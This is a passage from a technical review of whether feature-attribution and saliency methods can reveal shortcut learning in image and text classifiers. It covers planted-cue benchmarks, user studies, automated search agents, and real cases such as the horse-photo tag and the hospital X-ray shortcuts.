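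Including non-target attribution in the training raised accuracy on malignant images with a patch from 17% to 43%, while accuracy on those without a patch was still 88%. A patch still lowered accuracy on malignant images by 45 percentage points, so much of the network's dependence on patches remained. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as largely debiased, because its average accuracy on images without patches, 81%, equalled that of a network trained on unbiased data.

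### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit that applies even to a single feature. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus a baseline value, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

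With one feature, completeness leaves the method no choice. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, the score has to be $f(1)-f(0)$. Three functions that all start at $f(0)=0$ show what this leaves out:

| Function | Score at $x=1$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, with $f(x)=x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 at $x=0.5$, then falls through 1 at $x=1$ | 1 | Output falls |
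| Rises to 1 at $x=0.5$, then stays flat | 1 | No change |

Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output is rising or falling at $x=1$. The first two functions have the same score, so any rule based on it returns "rising" with the same probability $p$ for both. The rule is then right about the first function with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a random guess. Linearity helps to extend the argument to models with many features.

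The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such look-alikes. Neural networks easily meet this requirement, but if the model were known to be linear, the score divided by the distance from the baseline would give the slope exactly. The theorem further requires that the question concern behaviour in a region small enough that the function can compensate elsewhere.

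Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to identifying spurious features and to advising people how to change a decision. For example, a feature with a zero score may still affect the model's output, because the output could rise and return to its starting value between the baseline and the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) makes a related criticism, showing formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

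However, this worst-case result shows only that a score can't guarantee a correct answer for every model in the class. The score may still be useful for the networks people train. The result also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient, which gives the correct slopes in the table.

The theorem is less of a problem for a timestamp that is either present or absent. If the baseline is the same image without the timestamp, completeness makes the total score equal to the timestamp's effect on the output. The theorem matters more for cues that vary by degree, such as brightness, because the effect of a large change may be a poor predictor of the effect of a small one.

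### Interaction scores and edits

An interaction score measures how much the effect of one feature depends on another. With $v$ the output when only the listed features are present, the score for two features is

$$I_{12}=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

For an image with two marks, it distinguishes rules that have the same Shapley values:

| Rule | Output with both, one and neither mark | Shapley value of each mark | Interaction score |
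|---|---|---|---|
| Both marks needed | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either mark enough | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Marks add up | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction score also distinguishes the two models of signs, with a score of 1 for $f$ and 0 for $g$. But a 64 × 64 image has about 8.4 million pairs of pixels, so in practice someone has to group the pixels into objects first. If a rule needs three marks at once, every pair scores zero unless it is also tested with the third mark present. Interaction scores also depend on what replaces a missing feature, so they don't solve the problem of absence. Neither SMERF nor *XAI-TRIS* tested interaction scores, so these benchmarks provide no evidence of how well the scores work on trained image networks.

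Better evidence supports editing the image and running the model again. Kim and colleagues used images that differed in one object to establish their networks' rules, which could not be determined from integrated gradients maps. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. In the one-feature example, evaluating the function just above and just below $x=1$ is enough to tell the three functions apart.

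The edits have to match the kind of signal the model relies on. To test reliance on lightness, the developer should change the whole image. For a rule with two marks, they need to test all four combinations, because changing one mark at a time can't distinguish the XOR rule from a rule that uses only one of the marks for some inputs. To test reliance on an absence, they have to add the missing feature and record each class's raw score.

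Swapping regions between two images is less informative because it adds one thing and removes another at once. When Hesse and colleagues applied such a method to the green-pixel network, it correctly picked out the green pixel but could not show whether the pixel's presence or absence mattered. Edits also need controls like the random patches. The number of combinations doubles with each feature, so a developer can test every combination of ten marks with 1,024 versions of an image, but cannot test every combination of thousands of pixels.

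## Finding a cue nobody told the investigator about

If the X-ray developers suspect the timestamp, they can confirm it by choosing images with a timestamp, computing the maps for the cancer score, and looking at the top-left corner. If they suspect nothing, they have to come across images that contain the cue, compute the maps for the class it indicates, notice the corner among everything else on the map, and realise that it shouldn't matter. High test accuracy won't reveal the problem because, as Delzer and Bender point out, test images often contain the same shortcut as the training images.

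Most planted-signal benchmarks test only whether attribution maps highlight a cue the experimenter already knows about. The experimenter runs the attribution method on images that contain the cue and compares each map with a mask of the planted region.

An investigator may miss a cue, however good the saliency maps are, because none of the images they inspect contain it. If a fraction $p$ of images contain the cue, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen images does is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a cue in 1% of images, a sample of 50 images gives a chance of about 40%. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted some cues in only one of every 3,000 training images, which would reduce the chance to less than 2% for a sample of that size.

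### Measures for known and unknown cues

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tests both tasks. Besides the hand X-rays described earlier, it uses knee X-rays sorted by grade of arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted cue (the tag, the stripes or the blurred background) marks one class in each dataset. The spurious score separates shortcut models, which rely on a cue, from normal models, which ignore all three.

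Let $E_s$ and $E_n$ be the maps for a shortcut model and a normal model, $x$ an image without the cue, $x^+$ the same image with it, and $g$ the mask of the cue. The study compares maps by structural similarity (SSIM):

$$\begin{aligned}\text{K-SSD}&=\text{SSIM}\big(E_s(x^+),\,g\big), &\quad \text{CCM}&=\text{SSIM}\big(E_s(x),\,E_n(x)\big),\\ \text{FAM}&=\text{SSIM}\big(E_n(x^+),\,E_s(x^+)\big), &\quad \text{FAM-GT}&=\text{SSIM}\big(E_n(x^+),\,g\big).\end{aligned}$$

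K-SSD, the known spurious signal detection measure, should be high. CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, covers the case where a developer has only images without the cue. If it is high, the shortcut model's maps look normal, so they give the developer no reason for concern. The two false alarm measures, FAM and FAM-GT, should be low, because a normal model's map shouldn't highlight a cue that the model ignores.

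These are the results for the tag. Each cell gives the values for hands, knees and dogs:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| FAM-GT | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |
| CCM | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |
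| FAM | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |

On hand X-rays, the shortcut models' maps have a similarity to the mask of 0.65 to 0.81, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for normal models, which ignore the tag. For SmoothGrad on knees, the two groups' similarities are almost equal. For the gradient on dogs, the normal models' maps match the mask better than the shortcut models' maps do. A developer therefore can't conclude much from seeing a highlighted tag. Clark and colleagues found the same with watermarks in 2026.

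K-SSD was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets with the blurred background, so the methods seem to fail even when the developer knows about the blur. But an appendix table appears to give the same comparison for hand X-rays with values of 0.49 to 0.92, and Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### What the similarity scores can't show

Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high, because two random images score close to zero. These thresholds are a poor guide for a small tag because its mask is almost entirely blank. SSIM counts two blank areas as a perfect match, so a faint map can score well without highlighting the tag. The blur's mask covers the whole background, so a map that concentrates on a few informative pixels would score badly, as with the bamboo forests. Some of the difference between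 the tag and the blur may come from the size of their masks.

CCM is even harder to interpret. By the same rule of thumb, the gradient's CCM of 0.37 on hands means that the two models' maps look only weakly alike. That isn't necessarily a warning, because two normal models trained from different random starting weights would also produce different maps, and the study doesn't report how different. A developer also usually has no normal model to compare against. The conclusion that the methods give no useful warning may well be right, but these scores aren't enough to support it.

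The study also tested two other types of explanation. TCAV, a concept-based method, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those as concepts, but did not detect the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores for shortcut and normal models were too similar to tell apart. Automatic concept discovery might avoid this problem, but the segmentation step of one such method isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

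Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's loss for one test image. When the model relied on the tag, more of the top-ranked images for a tagged test image also had tags. The developer still has to choose a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked ones have in common. A standard quality measure for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share was higher for shortcut models, so it could falsely reassure the developer.

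### Two hundred people rate a model

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals, and the others did not. The control group saw only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
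|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led unwarned participants to reject the shortcut model conclusively, and only TCAV led warned participants to do so. The explanations did have some effect. Unwarned participants gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 with any of the three explanations and 4 without one, and the researchers mark the three lower ratings as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale. The medians are also coarse. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

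The participants do not represent the developers the paper is about very well. Only 51 of the 200 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. The participants also judged a dog classifier, so the results are weak evidence of what radiologists would notice on an X-ray.

The question was also indirect. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues found in pilot studies for a different experiment (*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 2022) that people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A high rating may therefore come from someone who found the cue and didn't mind it.

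### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations might contain evidence of a shortcut even if people miss it. To measure this, they replaced the person with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a shortcut model or a clean one. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss $\ell$ in bits is

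$$\ell=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal to use this formula, so the reported score is simply their accuracy on explanations from new models. Guessing gives 0.5.

For each cue, the researchers trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones to name shapes. They used 70 of each to train the classifier and kept the other 30 for testing. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. Integrated gradients represented feature attribution:

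| Dataset | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Rendered rooms (3D Shapes) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Explanations by influential training examples scored higher than the maps on flat shapes (0.80 to 0.89) but lower on rendered rooms (0.68 to 0.87). Most surprisingly, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on maps of rendered rooms that lacked the cue and belonged to classes it never marked, though a person would see nothing suspicious in those maps.

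Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier measures by making artificial heatmaps for a striped dataset, some ideal and some pure noise. K-SSD was 1.00 for the ideal maps and 0.97 for the noise, whereas their own score was 0.82 and 0.51.

However, only the person in this experiment doesn't know the cue. The classifier learned from 70 models labeled as having the same shortcut, which is much more help than a developer with one suspect model has. Cardozo and colleagues concede that the information is often imperceptible to people and that the classifier needs prior knowledge. Training the classifier on the square and testing it on the stripe would come closer to discovering an unknown cue.

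The near-perfect scores on unrelated images may also reflect a side effect of how easy the shortcut made training. A model with an easy shortcut may finish training with more confident outputs or smaller gradients, which could change all its maps. The classifier could then detect that training had been unusually easy without revealing anything about a square in the corner. The experiment shows that the maps contain information about the type of model, but it doesn't provide a way to find the shortcut.

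### Why people noticed the snow

The best-known evidence that explanations help people discover shortcuts comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, then showed the same images with LIME explanations.

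| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They gave the model with the planted backgrounds median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 with the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, respectively, and gave a normal model 4, 4 and 3. Most said the maps for the planted-background model did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected a model trained on mislabelled images more firmly (1, 2 and 1), but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

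Several differences help explain why the husky study had a clearer result than the 2022 study. Snow and bamboo forests are large, familiar things that people can easily name, whereas a slight blur has no obvious outline on a map. About half of the ten images in the husky study also contained snow, and the classifier's only two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Anyone comparing those mistakes had a good chance of finding the cue without LIME, and 12 students mentioned snow before seeing LIME's explanations.

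Ribeiro and colleagues also prompted the participants by asking directly how the algorithm told the animals apart, both before and after showing the explanations. Asking the same question twice suggests to people that their first answer missed something. No group looked at the plain images twice, so the study can't separate the effect of LIME from that of a second look. The increase from 12 to 25 is large enough that LIME probably helped, but the cue was easy and the conditions were favourable.

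In another experiment in the same paper, crowd workers compared explanations from two text classifiers trained to separate posts about atheism and Christianity, and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. The first classifier was 94.0% accurate on its own test set but only 57.3% accurate on web pages from elsewhere. The second, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The workers did much better when an algorithm selected documents whose explanations together covered the important words than when the documents were random. But they could compare the flawed model with a cleaned one, and someone looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have a cleaned model.

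### Comparing maps with simpler tools

A saliency map has to be more useful than looking at the model's predictions. Sixt and colleagues tested other kinds of explanation against this standard, using rendered animals made of eight blocks. The two species differ in the position of their legs, but colour and block shape also correlate with the species. To find out what the model used, they changed one attribute at a time and rendered the animal again. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9%, and the irrelevant background colour 2.6%. Changing the animal's colour pushed the output mostly one way, while the background's effect had no consistent direction.

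In the main study, 240 people rated each attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the model. Some saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the model's output. They did better than people shown automatically discovered concepts and about as well as people shown counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the output, although counterfactuals helped people judge some attributes more accurately. *Two4Two* (2021) reports that in a smaller study of 30 people with a similar display, only 43% found a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias, while 83% to 90% correctly rejected irrelevant attributes. The studies did not include saliency maps, which would have trouble separating colour from shape because both occupy the same pixels.

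Casper and colleagues tested attribution maps on networks with planted triggers, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Even on images containing the trigger, most of the 16 methods did little better than an edge detector, if at all. The researchers also note that no method that explains existing images can find a trigger missing from those images. They therefore evaluated tools that synthesise images to produce the suspicious output, and asked whether people could recognise the trigger in the results. These tools needed no images of the trigger, but they also left much room for improvement.

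Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that many people in an online study of decision support spent little time on the explanations. A poor result in a user study may therefore reflect low effort as well as a bad method.

### Automated searches in 2025 and 2026

This search can be automated. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent a vision model and a target object, such as a vase, and asked it to find what the model relied on besides the object itself. The agent generates or edits images to test a hypothesis. It then makes new images with and without the suspected attribute, and starts again if the model's scores don't differ as expected.

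The benchmark has 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score if, for example, a bird isn't on a beach. The self-checking agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents without the self-check. But when a language model judged which description was closer to the truth, it chose the self-checking agent's only about 60% of the time.

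Ten other models each relied on two attributes. Five of them required both attributes, and the agent found both in four of those. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and the agent found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It also did worse on models with unusual reliances, such as an apron detector that responds more to men. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's expectations limit the hypotheses it considers. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so newer agents may do better.

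Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated a similar search for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short computer programs, such as a test for the word "never". The system keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. To check reliance, it rewrites a text $x$ as $x'$, removing the pattern but preserving the meaning, and measures

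$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x),$$

where $y$ is the label that the pattern predicts. A clearly negative average means that the model was using the pattern. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, a similar model. The two models can thus rely on different patterns in the same data.

The patterns included word overlap and negation, which are well-known shortcuts for this task. A language model may have read about them, so finding them is weak evidence that the system can discover something new. The system confirmed no shortcuts in sentiment classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava call this result correct, but without a planted cue nobody knows what, if anything, it missed.

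Some of this work still uses attribution. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) looks for sounds that recur in the parts of recordings that an explanation marks as important, and gives them to people to check. On datasets with controlled correlations, this revealed a model that used laughter to predict applause. Listeners don't have to spot the pattern one recording at a time, but a person still has to decide whether laughter is a legitimate cue.

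### A protocol for a blind test

A blind test keeps the cue secret from the people or systems searching for it. The following design draws on the strengths and weaknesses of these studies:

1. **Have one team plant the cues and another search for them.** Include a small mark, a change to the whole image, and a cue whose absence matters. Avoid famous examples, which participants or language models might guess.
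2. **Train several models of each kind.** Some should rely on a cue, some should see it equally often in every class, and some should never see it. Confirm reliance by changing the cue and observing the output. Don't tell the searchers how many models have a shortcut.
3. **Fix the images before computing any explanations.** Every group should see the same images, with the cue as common as it would be in practice. Record how many contain it, and analyse images with and without it separately.
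4. **Compare the explanations with simpler tools.** One group should see only predictions, another a grid sorted by output, and another an edge filter presented as a saliency map. The last group shows how often people find a cue just because something outlined it.
5. **Ask an open question first.** "What does this model use to decide?" should come before any list of attributes or warning about shortcuts. Ask about deployment last and separately.
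6. **Let the searchers test their guesses.** Give every group the same number of edited images to run through the model, and require a specific prediction, such as "adding a tag will change the answer to pre-puberty". Check it on new images.
7. **Score detections and false alarms together.** Suppose searchers report a shortcut in 60% of shortcut models and 40% of clean ones. If a tenth of real models have a shortcut, only 14% of the reports will be about those models. Graders who don't know which tool a searcher used should decide whether each answer names the planted cue.
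8. **Recruit enough of the right people.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%, a study needs roughly 100 people per group. They should resemble the intended users, and the researchers should record how long each person looks at the explanations.

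## Shortcuts found in real datasets

Nobody keeps a record of the shortcuts that enter a dataset by accident. A researcher who finds one can confirm that the model relies on it, but can't tell how many others the search missed. Such a finding is therefore evidence for an attribution method only if the method's map led to the discovery and a check that didn't use the map confirmed that the model relies on the shortcut.

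A model that scores well on tests by using a shortcut in its dataset is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pre-trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes local patterns in several areas of an image and applies a linear classifier to the result. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

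The LRP heatmaps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the other classifier often highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Across the test set, the classifier also found a considerably larger share of horses with tags than without.

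The edits confirmed the shortcut that the heatmaps had suggested. Clark and colleagues later found that LRP highlights watermarks even when they carry no information, which weakens the heatmaps as evidence but not the edits. The network's heatmap didn't change when the tag disappeared, so LRP doesn't highlight the tag for every model. This is only a rough control, because the two classifiers had different designs and needed different LRP rules.

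### Clustering the heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid by summing the scores in each cell.
3. Link each map to its $k$ most similar maps, where $k=\log n$ for $n$ maps. Set $W_{ij}=1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.
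4. Compute the eigenvalues of $L=D-W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing each map's number of links. (The experiments used a normalised version of $L$.)
5. Look for a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many clusters there are.
6. Assign the maps to clusters and have a person look at examples from each.

The eigenvalues indicate the number of clusters because each group of maps with no links to the others contributes one eigenvalue of zero. For example, four maps that form two linked pairs have eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters.

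SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by the hurdles at riding events, by the tag in upright photographs, and by the tag in wide ones. Clustering the photographs or the network's maps did not separate the tagged images. But the researchers already knew about the tag from heatmaps, so the result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut.

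SpRAy revealed a shortcut in the aeroplane class that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. Aeroplane photographs usually got plain blue margins, and the network had learned to use them. When the researchers later changed the padding, it strongly affected the network's output.

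With SpRAy, a person still has to recognise that a cluster reflects a shortcut. The method also compares maps cell by cell, so it would probably have trouble with a cue whose position varies between images. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to datasets with too many classes for anyone to compare all the eigenvalues by hand.

### Medical shortcuts found by testing elsewhere

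The best-known medical cases began with test results. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. These are the AUROCs of networks trained at one or both of the first two:

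| Training data | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint network's AUROC of 0.931 is misleading, because within each hospital system it scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The combined figure is higher because most comparisons between a patient with pneumonia and one without use one patient from each system, and a network can get these right by giving Mount Sinai's X-rays higher scores. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

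To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each system and varied only how common pneumonia was in each. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one system as in the other, the networks did better on new X-rays from those two systems than networks trained on balanced data, but they did no better on X-rays from Indiana.

Heatmaps had a minor part in this. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. They also mapped the regions that led it to identify an image as coming from the NIH. The laterality labels, which mark the patient's left or right side, were among the influential features. These maps show which features can identify an X-ray's origin, but not which features the pneumonia networks used.

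The Indiana results are also imprecise because they include only 39 cases of pneumonia. The confidence interval for the joint network's AUROC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The joint network still had a higher AUROC in Indiana than either single-source network, so the clearest harm from the shortcut was that it inflated the estimate of how well the network would work elsewhere.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported a similar problem with COVID-19 detectors in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they first saw performance drop on new datasets, then looked for the cause using saliency maps, generated images and manual edits. The maps helped to explain the drop because they often emphasised laterality markers, image corners or the diaphragm as well as, or instead of, the lungs, according to the Allen School (2021),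 the researchers' department at the University of Washington.

The evidence on skin lesions is also mainly behavioural. A 2019 study by Winkler and others linked surgical ink markings to a melanoma network's diagnostic performance. In the experiment with coloured patches described earlier, Hesse and colleagues already knew about the patches, and they exposed the network's continued reliance on them by editing the images rather than by reading the maps.

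### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now use a foundation model, a large network trained without task labels, to turn each image into a list of numbers. If those numbers reflect a shortcut, every classifier built on them may inherit it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts. Their paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

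Without a class score to explain, they explained why a model treats two images as similar. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number for image $x$, the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is $\sum_k\Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP on each of these numbers and multiplies the results for the two images:

$$R_{ij}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}_i\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\,\mathrm{LRP}_j\big(\Phi_k(x')\big).$$

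$R_{ij}$ is high if pixel $i$ in one image and pixel $j$ in the other together make the images similar.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a model adapted to medical images, and found that it treated pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had text printed on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It made no errors on the NIH images, all of which were negative, but wrongly flagged 40% (10 of 25) of the negative images from the collection that supplied the COVID-19 cases. This difference is consistent with the classifier relying on printed text but doesn't confirm it, because 25 images is a small sample and the two sources may differ in other ways.

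The evidence from ordinary photographs is stronger. The researchers built classifiers for eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish on three general-purpose models: CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to match altered versions of the same image. BiLRP suggested that CLIP used a logo to recognise garbage trucks, and that all three models focused on the people in fish photographs. The researchers then added the logo to every truck photograph, and separately tested only the fish photographs that contained people, rebalancing the classes. The table gives the accuracies in per cent:

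| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and that of the other models by at most 0.6, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain CLIP's drop. Removing the internal features that responded most to text brought CLIP's accuracy on photographs with the logo back to 85.0%. This is good confirmation, although earlier work had already reported that image classifiers use logos to recognise garbage trucks. The fish result is weaker because the second test used a different selection of photographs, which may have been harder.

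Kauffmann and colleagues also found a shortcut with no particular location. A simple detector of manufacturing defects measured each image's distance from a set of defect-free examples. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted the defects, but also gave some weight to the background. The researchers added a step that converts the image to frequencies and back, which leaves the output unchanged but lets LRP score each frequency. Much of the background's contribution came from high frequencies, meaning fine pixel-level detail. Switching to a smoother way of shrinking the images raised the share of defects the detector missed from 4% to 26%, even though it improved image quality. Blurring the detector's input removed nearly all of this sensitivity.

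### Testing attribution ranks over a whole dataset

A network may also use a patient's sex as a shortcut, and this can be hard to see on an X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, which tests for this by comparing three models. The test model is the one suspected of using the shortcut, the baseline learns the same task from sex-balanced data, and the attribute model predicts sex.

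OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. This gives one list of ranks per model: $R_T$ for the test model, $R_A$ for the attribute model and $R_B$ for the baseline. It then predicts $R_T$ and $R_A$ from $R_B$ by linear regression, and correlates what is left over:

$$\rho=\mathrm{Corr}\big(R_T-\hat R_T(R_B),\;R_A-\hat R_A(R_B)\big).$$

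A high $\rho$ means that the test model differs from the baseline in the same regions where the attribute model does. Because all three models receive the same images, the regression can also remove some of the attribution that any model gives to bright or sharp-edged regions.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They deliberately skewed the training data. For faces, they used 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As they made the training data for faces and X-rays more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces, while accuracy on the worst-performing group rose.

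To check the regions independently, they reduced the influence of regions linked to the shortcut and increased that of regions linked to the task. With a ResNet-50 on faces, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 21% to 75%. Applying the same adjustments in the wrong places left that accuracy at 21% on average. On X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose from 26% to 30% with one network and fell from 35% to 33% with another. The regions are therefore well supported for faces but not for X-rays.

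OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions 10,000 times, which treats them as independent. But a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 has only 49 cells, and even the coarser of OSCAR's grids divides the image into 196 regions, so neighbouring regions get similar scores and the p-values are probably too small. The method also needs images that line up with one another, and someone has to name the attribute beforehand, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects.

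### Confirming a suspected shortcut

Each of these studies did part of what is needed to confirm a shortcut. A full check of the X-ray developers' timestamp would have four steps:

1. **Turn the map into a prediction.** "The network uses the timestamp" becomes "removing the timestamp will lower the cancer score". Form the prediction on one set of images and test it on another.
2. **Edit the cue in and out.** Remove the timestamp from images that have it, add it to images that don't, and compare the raw scores. Make a similar edit elsewhere in each image to measure the effect of editing itself. For a cue with no location, such as fine detail, change how the images are processed.
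3. **Repeat the edits on a model that didn't learn the shortcut.** As with planted watermarks, the best control has the same architecture and balanced training data. If the edits affect both models equally, the shortcut isn't the reason.
4. **Test on data where the correlation is broken.** This shows how much the shortcut matters in practice. Images from another hospital are the most realistic test, but a drop there doesn't identify the cause, because hospitals differ in many ways.

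The horse study did the second step well, but for the third it had only a different type of classifier. Zech and colleagues did the fourth step and showed that the imbalance between hospitals mattered, but their main experiments did not identify which marks in the image the pneumonia networks used.

### Searches that find nothing

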